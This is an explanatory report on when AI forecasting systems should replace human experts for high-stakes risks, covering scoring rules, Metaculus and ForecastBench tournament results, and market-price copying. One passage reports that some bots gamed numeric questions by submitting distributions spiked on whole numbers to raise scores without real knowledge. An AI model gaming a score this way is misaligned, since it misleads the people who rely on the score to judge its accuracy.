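# When AI forecasts should replace expert judgment about high-stakes risks

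## Who forecasts high-stakes risks and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on a future event by weighing news, history and argument, where no statistical model covers the whole question. Governments, insurers and health agencies rely on it for pandemics, wars, cyberattacks and accidents involving artificial intelligence. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Now systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do it too. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten such systems finished just behind ten paid human professionals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Institutions with their own specialists therefore need to decide when to act on an AI system's probability instead of their specialists'.

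Suppose a health agency must decide this month whether to spend $1 billion on a stockpile of vaccine against a strain of bird flu. If the strain begins to spread between people within two years and the agency has no vaccine, the extra harm will come to $10 billion. On these invented figures, the purchase is worth making if the probability of spread exceeds 10%. A panel of virologists and epidemiologists estimates 20%, while an AI forecaster estimates 2%. The agency must decide before it can learn which estimate was closer, so it has to judge the forecasters by something other than the outcome of this forecast.

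### Four sources of a probability

The panel consists of domain experts, who specialize in the subject of the question and may or may not have a record as forecasters. They read the literature and their own data, perhaps run an epidemic model, and then each give a figure. The panel takes the median or discusses the question until it agrees on an answer. Often, experts give no figure. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, which makes the claim almost impossible to prove wrong.

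Superforecasters are people, usually generalists, identified by their outstanding accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They typically start from a reference class of past events, asking for example how often animal flu strains have jumped to humans, and then adjust for what is different this time. Metaculus pays a similar group, its Pro forecasters, to set the human benchmark in its tournaments. It selects them for their accuracy and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

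A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one probability. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform's crowd forecast is a median that accounts for the age of each prediction. A prediction market produces a probability through trading. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 20 cents, the market's probability for that event is roughly 20%.

An AI forecaster, which tournaments call a bot, is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) include only predictions that someone can later score against the outcome, which excludes a chatbot's general remarks about bird flu.

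### Inside an AI forecaster

According to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on the final prediction step, recent systems split the question, retrieve evidence, pool several forecasts and correct the result statistically. For the vaccine question, the system might estimate an 8% chance that the strain gains the ability to pass between people and a 25% chance that an outbreak then escapes containment, which gives a 2% chance of both. It makes these estimates by searching, reading the results, and using what it has read to search again.

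Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes one run of a system from the company FutureSearch, which was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. It explained that halving the rate would require a remedy for more than 200 viruses, successful trials, wide adoption for a mild illness, and a way of measuring the drop. A competing system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, since all three could share a mistake and nobody will know before 2040.

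In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the model searches for evidence in a loop of at most ten steps. After each search, it rewrites a short note containing its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on both sides and the open questions. The system runs the whole loop five times from scratch and averages the forecasts, because a single run can be far from the average. On one question, five runs that all began at 50% diverged to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points because their early searches found different evidence.

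The best way to merge the runs remains unsettled. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that a model told to read all the forecasts and pick a final number did worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. They got better results from a "supervisor" model that looks for where the runs disagree and searches for facts to settle those disagreements. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a version of this did worse than the plain average.

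Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge. An event with a true chance of 85% might come out at 60%. Their remedy is Platt scaling, which stretches probabilities away from 50%:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(raw) + b

With a = 2 and b = 0, the correction squares the odds, so 60% becomes 69% and 10% becomes 1.2%. The agency's decision could therefore depend on a constant that developers fitted to questions about other subjects. Limits on the output can matter as much. Murphy's system restricts each submitted probability to between 2% and 98%, so a submitted 2% may represent an estimate of one in fifty or one in a million.

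Metaculus instructs its house bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes. It also tells them that good forecasters lean toward the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for most tournament questions, but it is much less clear whether it helps in forecasting rare, abrupt changes, such as the outbreaks that vaccine stockpiles exist for.

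### Where the scoring habit came from

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and published the results in 2005. His main finding, as he described it in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, recounts that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, though they clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates, which retellings tend to omit. The study offered no prizes and promised anonymity, so the experts may not have done their best. From 2011 to 2013 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting contest among five research programmes on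 more than 200 questions, which Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group by 60%, and Tetlock and colleagues credit better statistical pooling with the largest share of the gain, ahead of training and teamwork. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into teams of their own. These superforecasters beat every other group in the second year and did not fall back toward the average, which is hard to explain by luck.

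In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models. They found surprisingly little robust evidence that top forecasters beat domain experts, although people often take this history to show that they do. An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the virologists on the panel.

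### How the scores work

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score for its running comparison of models and people. On its scale, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some papers, including one by Mellers and colleagues, add the squared gaps for Yes and for No, which doubles every score on a two-way question. The superforecasters in that paper averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question, which is excellent on the doubled scale but on the usual one is no better than always answering 50%.

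The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero when that probability is 100% and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. In an example from Metaculus, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event occurs and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A cruder rule, such as awarding the probability placed on the correct answer, is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six would score better on average by answering 5% than by giving the honest answer of 17%.

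Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score, the difference between their log scores multiplied by 100. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, gives the form for a question that resolves Yes, that is, one where the event turns out to have happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot's probability / Pros' probability)

If the question resolves No, the score uses the probabilities of No instead. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bot did worse. Liptay calculates that a forecaster who randomly answers 28% or 72%, when the true chance is always 50%, averages −11.3 against someone who answers 50%.

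Suppose now that the panel and the AI forecaster had answered three questions about the flu strain, all since resolved.

| Question | Outcome | Panel | Brier | Log | AI forecaster | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cases in a second country by June | No | 40% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Regulator approves the vaccine by September | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
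| Spread between people within two years | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 | 2% | 0.96 | −3.91 |
| Average | | | 0.35 | −0.94 | | 0.33 | −1.37 |

The AI forecaster wins on the Brier score and loses on the log score. Its head-to-head scores are +41, +59 and −230, an average of −44. The two scoring rules give different results only because of the third question, where 2% was a confident mistake, which the log score penalizes far more heavily than the Brier score does. An agency that fears an unforeseen pandemic above all has some reason to prefer the log score, but that choice depends on a judgment about which errors are worse, which can't be settled by calculation.

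If the strain had not spread, the AI forecaster would have won on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.007 against 0.15. Three questions are too few, and Metaculus expects considerable noise even with 100. Related questions add to the noise because one surprise can settle several at once. In its 2024 tournament, Metaculus gave each of N logically linked questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three linked questions counted as one and a half.

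Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the events given a 20% probability, about 20% should happen. In the 2024 tournament that Liptay analysed, events to which the bots gave 29% happened 12% of the time. A simple adjustment can fix this kind of error, but it can't make a forecaster better informed. A forecaster who gives every question the long-run average is well calibrated but tells the agency nothing specific to this strain. Liptay therefore also measured discrimination, which is how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that don't. The gap was 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the bots of that time.

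### Why a score needs the same questions

If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster answers f, the expected Brier score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error, and it is zero when f = p, which is why the score is proper. The second term depends only on the event's probability, so skill cannot reduce it. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and about 0.01 on events with a 1% chance. Someone who forecasts zero for every 1% event also averages 0.01, so the Brier score barely distinguishes a skilled forecaster of rare disasters from someone who always rules them out.

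Ordinary tournaments have the same problem in a milder form. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions that Metaculus put to bots resolved No. A forecaster who knew only this and answered 20% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.16. When Murphy compared forecasting systems, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. The health agency would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing a vendor's AI forecaster that scored 0.05 with a panel that scored 0.20, unless both had answered the same questions at the same time with access to the same news.

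### Three roles for an AI forecast

Even with good scores, the agency has to decide whether to treat the 2% as one input among several, as a default that a person may override, or as the sole judgment.

When the AI forecast is used as an input, the agency averages its 2% with the panel's 20%. The plain average is 11%, and the agency buys the vaccine. Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds, which gives 6.7%, and the agency then doesn't buy it. The agency therefore needs to choose the averaging method before anyone sees the numbers. An AI forecast used this way doesn't have to be more accurate than the panel's, provided it adds something the panel lacks. The system of Alur and colleagues, for example, did slightly worse than prices on liquid prediction markets, but a combination of the two beat the prices alone.

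The 2% is the default, and it stands unless an official gives a reason to depart from it, such as laboratory results that no search engine can find. Overrides are easy to abuse. The Astral Codex Ten blogger asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow AI development, a cause he supports, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He set the forecasts aside because the question seemed unlike those on which such systems have proved themselves, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they conflicted with his worldview. His reason may be good. Keeping a written record of overrides and scoring it later would show whether such reasons are usually good.

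Deference means adopting someone else's probability as your own, and replacement is deference that gives the expert's own estimate no weight. If the AI forecast replaces the panel's, the agency plans on 2% and buys nothing. The virologists might still write the questions, a task at which Tetlock thinks experts excel. Replacement requires stronger evidence than the other two roles do. The AI forecaster must be accurate on questions of this kind, and the panel's 20% must add no information once the agency knows the 2%. An AI forecaster can outscore every member of the panel and still fail the second condition if the panel has information that the search tools cannot find.

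## Live tournaments between AI systems and skilled human forecasters

An agency can compare an AI forecaster's accuracy with that of skilled people by looking at tournaments in which both answer the same questions. The most reliable tournaments ask about events that have not happened yet, because a language model may have read the answers to questions about the past. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs, but Karger and colleagues point out that these dates are usually estimates and that later rounds of training can add newer facts. A fixed list of questions also becomes less useful as cutoffs advance, and developers have a financial motive to tune their systems to it. With questions about future events, a system gets no help from memorized answers or tuning to old ones. People and bots also work from the same news, which is hard to arrange for questions about the past.

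Live tests are slow and small. A season yields about a hundred questions that both sides have answered, nearly all of them about the next few months. By the time the results appear, developers have usually moved on to newer models.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

FutureEval, in which Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro forecasters since the third quarter of 2024, is the closest thing to a fair match. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the fifth comparison ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Outside developers entered 111 bots, and Metaculus added several dozen of its own. The bots answered 297 questions that counted, on subjects including elections, health, space and sport. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which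 Metaculus picked at random from each week's list, within some scheduling constraints.

The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had an hour and a half at the end of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored only the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so neither side could gain by updating later.

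For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus compared the median forecast of the ten Pros with the median forecast of ten bots. It picked the ten bots with the best scores on the 198 questions that the Pros had not answered, because picking them by their scores on the questions the Pros did answer would have favoured bots that had been lucky.

Here are the bot team's head-to-head scores for all six seasons. The summer 2026 result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into its equivalent on a single yes-or-no question where the Pros gave 60% to the outcome that occurred.

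| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 60% |

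The 95% interval is the range of long-run averages that fit the season's results reasonably well. For summer 2026, it is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

A score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the Pros', for example 49% where the Pros gave 60%. That is a large disadvantage if it persists over a hundred questions. A score of −1 corresponds to 59.4% against 60%, a difference that would change hardly any decisions.

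Through the first four seasons, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the gap between AI systems and skilled human forecasters. The gap then narrowed from mid-2025 to early 2026 by far more than chance would explain, since the intervals for those two seasons are far apart. The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Newer models account for part of the jump. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series. The procedure around the model also matters more than it did. Metaculus enters bots that run different models with the same short prompt and a news search, and the best of these placed second in the second quarter of 2025, fourteenth that autumn and eighteenth in spring 2026. An official who asks an ordinary chatbot the bird flu question is therefore not using the kind of system that matched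 the Pros.

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own analyses, notes that human forecasters, including the Pros, also use language models. FutureEval therefore compares skilled people who have AI tools with AI systems that run on their own.

### Inside the averages

In spring 2026, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. Large wins in a log score come from the other side's confident mistakes. One example on Metaculus's website is a question about how bots would place in one of the platform's own quarterly cups. The Pros looked up the standings, saw two Metaculus bots ranked 277th and 299th, and gave a probability of 0.7% to the outcome that occurred. The bots failed to find the standings and gave it 81%, on the assumption that AI was doing well.

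That question alone gained the bots about 475 points. In a season of 99 questions, it would have shifted the average by 4.8 points, several times the gap in either 2026 season. It is also a case where the score didn't reflect good research, since the bots guessed better even though the Pros had better information.

Human forecasters look better in the individual rankings than in the team result. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Metaculus ranked Pros and bots by total peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same questions. The top Pro averaged 25.3 points a question, and the top bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5. Wilson reports that in summer only four of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

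Ranking by total score penalises anyone who skips questions, and bots crash or miss deadlines more often than Pros do. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions but averaged 23.2 points on them, a higher average than six of the Pros had. The interval around that average runs from 11 to 35, so the bot may just have been lucky. An agency can fix a missed question by running the bot again, but it may not notice a bad forecast.

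The bot team's result also depends on pooling forecasts. The best single bot in the spring qualifying round scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better. An agency that buys one system doesn't get the median forecast of ten rival systems, although it could run several and take the median itself. It would have to choose them carefully, because adding many weaker bots made the team worse.

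The spring bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, and +3.47 on numeric questions, which ask for probabilities across a range of values. A year earlier, the bots had been well behind on all three types. Metaculus warns against reading much into samples this small. If the pattern is real, it is slightly unwelcome for risk work, where the question is often a yes-or-no one about whether something will happen at all.

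The numeric result also calls for caution for a technical reason. When an answer must be a whole number, a bot can submit a distribution with spikes on whole numbers and nothing in between, which raises its score without reflecting any knowledge of the subject. People can't do this because they draw their distributions by hand on the website. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices them.

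### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

For spring 2026, Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally accurate, the Pros would still show a lead at least this big in about one season out of four. The result is weak evidence that the Pros are better, and Metaculus writes that it "should not be confused with a tie".

FutureEval's results for the fourth quarter of 2024 also showed no significant difference between bots and Pros, with an interval from −18.8 to +1. The bots then lost the next two seasons by 18 and 20 points, so anyone who had declared the two sides equal would have looked wrong within six months.

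The spring 2026 interval is much narrower and so more informative. On these figures, where the Pros gave 60%, the bots would have given between 57% at worst and 61% at best. Combining the spring and summer seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rough average of −1 and an interval from about −4 to 2. The right way to argue that the bots and Pros are equal is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies within that margin. The 2026 results fall within a margin of five points but not one point, and meeting the one-point margin would take a long time. Given the noise in the spring season, reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take around 1,650 shared questions, or about seventeen seasons.

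A margin of five points seems generous enough for most purposes, and by that standard the best bots and the Pros were about equally accurate on questions of this kind in 2026. But an average over 99 questions mostly reflects cases where the two sides roughly agreed. The health agency faces two forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, 2% against 20%. To decide which to believe, it would need the record on questions where the AI forecaster and skilled people were far apart, and a season contains only a handful of those.

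### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters rather than Metaculus's Pros, and uses far more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases a new question set every two weeks. Karger and colleagues describe the original design, in which each set has 1,000 questions and developers have 24 hours to submit answers. "Dataset questions" apply a template to regularly updated data, for example asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

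On dataset questions, the benchmark's record so far covers only forecasts of up to a year ahead. Each question asks for forecasts at eight distances, from a week to ten years, and the next distance after one year is three years. The first forecasts were made in July 2024, so none of the longer-range ones can be checked before mid-2027.

In the first round, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median was more accurate than the best AI system (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were about as accurate as the median member of the public. By October 2025, the public's median had dropped to 22nd place on the leaderboard. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

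*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017. A forecaster who was 13 percentage points away from the true probability on every question would score about that much worse than one who always gave the true probability. Entries from xAI and Cassi AI shared second place. xAI gave its Grok model search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. Cassi AI built a longer pipeline, in which one model weighs the reasoning of several others. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

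AI systems appear to have reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi AI's system was the closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41, followed by xAI's two entries at 0.16 and 0.15 and Google DeepMind's at 0.14.

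These p-values need to be read as carefully as the FutureEval ones, because "indistinguishable" covers both 0.41 and 0.14. A value of 0.41 means that the data barely favour either side. A value of 0.14 means that, if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would show a lead this large only about one time in seven. That is some evidence that they are still better than Google DeepMind's entry, though it falls short of the usual threshold.

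The AI systems did best on dataset questions, where they had caught up with the superforecasters by May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. The institute notes that models have a natural advantage there, because the work is largely looking up figures and calculating how often similar changes have happened. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

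### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and have not answered any of the questions given to the newest systems. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. Broadly, it estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered, and links distant rounds through forecasters who took part in both.

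Suppose an older model scored 0.12 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.15 on this year's. If the model was equally good both times, this year's questions were harder by 0.03, and a new system that scores 0.11 on them would have scored about 0.08 on the old ones. But the older model may have done worse this year only because its training data were more out of date. In that case, this year's questions look harder than they are, and the new system's adjusted score is better than it should be unless the institute corrects for the ageing. The published index is a rescaled version of the score, and *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their adjusted score had not changed.

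The most vocal critic is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. In July 2026, its *Not So Fast* complained that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made two years earlier. Those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company also thinks the questions are too easy for AI systems. Two of the institute's examples of market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records contain much of the information needed to answer them.

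An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, notes that developers enter many systems against a single human mark. It quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys who wrote that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If ten systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 16% chance of scoring better through luck, the chance that at least one would do so is over 80%. *The Copier Line* counted 527 forecasters on the board, although their luck is far from independent because so many of them answer the same questions.

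The institute concedes much of this in its July post, which notes that superforecasters last took part in 2024, that extrapolating from their results becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It says the evidence is more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them. The institute also promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment has said in advance that a single new round would only provide a newer comparison, which would become outdated in turn.

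A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a median cancels out individual errors. The objection is fair for single models, but it applies less to entries like Cassi AI's or xAI's, which pool several forecasts themselves.

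Almost everyone involved has money at stake. Good Judgment would lose business if clients came to see a cheap AI forecast as equivalent to its own, while Cassi AI and the other vendors would gain from the same belief. Metaculus has interests on both sides, because it runs tournaments for AI developers and also hires out its Pros. It advertises the Pros on the page carrying Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), its own version of the spring results. The institute benefits from attention to its benchmark, and a headline about parity attracts attention, though Good Judgment called the announcement clickbait.

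The frozen baseline would matter a great deal if ForecastBench were the only evidence, but FutureEval avoids most of the problem and reached nearly the same result. Its Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could confer. Metaculus picked the bot team using separate questions, which kept it from choosing bots that had merely been lucky on the scored ones. Good Judgment's July statement that Metaculus's Pros had won every contest "by a large margin" is out of date. It quoted a summary from May, and Metaculus published the spring results on 2 September.

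Two of Good Judgment's points still hold. FutureEval doesn't reward updating either, although a real risk assessment may run for months while the evidence changes, and neither contest draws its questions from people who have decisions to make. The company says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures. Nobody seems to have run the better contest it sensibly proposes, in which participants forecast and update continuously, public and private decision-makers nominate the questions, and an open dashboard shows every forecast.

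### The Metaculus Cup

The results that made headlines came from a looser contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is the platform's most popular tournament for people. Anyone may enter each season, including bots, though bots cannot win prizes. The questions are like those in FutureEval, such as who would win the Nepali elections or whether the United States would attack Iran.

Bots have risen quickly in the rankings. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. That summer a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, according to *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a press report that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted. In spring 2026 a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the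 Cup for the first time.

A bot called laertes probably won the cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, shortly before the end. Laertes led with 660.6 points, ahead of a person, benshindel, with 620.6, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but he compares cup placings to exhibition results and doesn't regard them as proof that the models are equal to the best people.

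A lead of 40 points is small. In the spring season of FutureEval, the difference between the two teams varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much noise, two equally good forecasters would finish a fifty-question cup at least 40 points apart about three times out of four. This estimate is rough because the Cup's scoring is somewhat different, and it probably understates the role of luck because single forecasters are noisier than team medians. When several strong bots and dozens of strong people compete, the winner is also likely to be both good and lucky.

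The turnover in the top ten fits this. Astral Codex Ten counted in July that only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were still there midway through the summer. Preseen-Chestnut, which had done very well in the spring, had fallen to 40th.

Large fields also make the placings look better than they are, because most entrants answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the lower half.

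Even so, the rise from 25th to eighth to third to first is hard to attribute to luck alone, and it is consistent with the better-controlled evidence from FutureEval. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. One surprise at 15% is not unusual, but together with the 0.7% that the Pros once gave on a similar question, it raises the question of whether skilled forecasters are slow to update about how well AI can forecast.

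### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims for AI, made a prediction that these tournaments can test. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, because some events are close to random given everything anyone could know beforehand, and that trained people are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

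Measured by the Brier score, good human teams would have little avoidable error left. Chess has no comparable limit on improvement, and machines became far better at it than people.

FutureEval is close to the contest Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since the Pros are trained, work as a team and use tools, although its questions mix geopolitics with car deliveries and petrol prices. Their prediction has held so far, as no bot team has beaten the Pros in any season. The scores rose steeply from −20 and then stayed just below zero for two seasons, as they would if they had reached a ceiling. But two seasons are too few to distinguish a ceiling from a continuing rise that happens to cross the human level in 2026. The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup doesn't refute the prediction, because so little separates first place from second.

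Differences between the Pros' and the bots' forecasts give some evidence on whether people are really near the limit. The spread of 18 points in the spring season is about the difference between saying 50% and saying 60%. If both sides were close to the true probabilities, they would nearly always give the same numbers, so one side or the other was often some way off, and at least part of the remaining error is avoidable.

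The room for improvement may still be modest. If the true chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 50% by only 2 points on average. To beat the Pros by 10 or 20 points, as the Pros used to beat the bots, an AI system would need to find many questions on which experienced people are badly wrong. That seems unlikely on ordinary questions about the next few months. It's much harder to say whether it's equally unlikely for unfamiliar risks, because people have had less practice forecasting them and may be much further from the best achievable accuracy.

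A bot team that finished clearly above zero on geopolitical questions for several seasons in a row would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They did not define "meaningfully", so people could still argue about whether the lead was large enough. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

An AI forecaster that never outperforms humans could still change how institutions work, because it is much cheaper and faster. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. In the report reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the forecasting initiative at the research organisation RAND, said that human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all the questions RAND wants to track, "let alone update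 them regularly". For many of those questions, the alternative to an AI forecast is no forecast, so an AI system doesn't need to beat the Pros to be worth using on them.

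## Comparisons with prediction markets and other crowds

An AI forecaster can match skilled people by estimating a probability from the evidence or by repeating a prediction market's price. Accuracy scores can't be used to distinguish the two methods, because market prices are usually accurate. Anyone can read a price for free, so where an active market exists, an AI forecast is worth paying for only if it improves on the price. A system that depends on repeating prices can't forecast questions that have no market.

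### The price in the prompt

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from four platforms. People trade for real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without trading. ForecastBench treats all four platforms' probabilities as market prices, and each of these questions comes with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

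A system that is shown market prices can score well by copying them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some used them. *The Copier Line* quotes one who wrote in 2024 that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

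ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price improves their forecasts. The scores below, from *The Copier Line*, use the benchmark's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | about 50 |
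| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, these models did little better than always answering 50%. When they were given the price, they would still have done better by copying it. They lack many of the tools that outside entries use, so the table probably understates how well a good system can forecast without the price.

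An AI system with web search can find the market price and copy it even when the prompt leaves it out. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on training models to search, reports that every model tested converges on the crowd's forecast when it has access to the price, without reliably beating that forecast, so the paper's main tests hide the price.

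The last two rows of the table show the result that drew attention in July 2026, when Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considered this important because such questions often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. But it gave no significance test for market questions alone, and a one-point lead is well within the noise. The system and the superforecaster median both scored clearly above copying the market price, which raises the question of whether either reliably beats it.

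### The August 2026 reanalysis

*The Copier Line* tests this for all 527 forecasters on the benchmark with at least 50 resolved market questions. It takes the squared error of each forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the same question, so a negative average means the forecaster beat the price. To see how much of each average might be luck, it redraws each forecaster's questions at random 2,000 times and recalculates the average each time. It then corrects for running 527 tests at once.

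After the correction, 442 of the 527 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Two would have been significantly better if tested alone. Cassi AI's system had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the price's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecaster median's score was 0.017 lower (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035).

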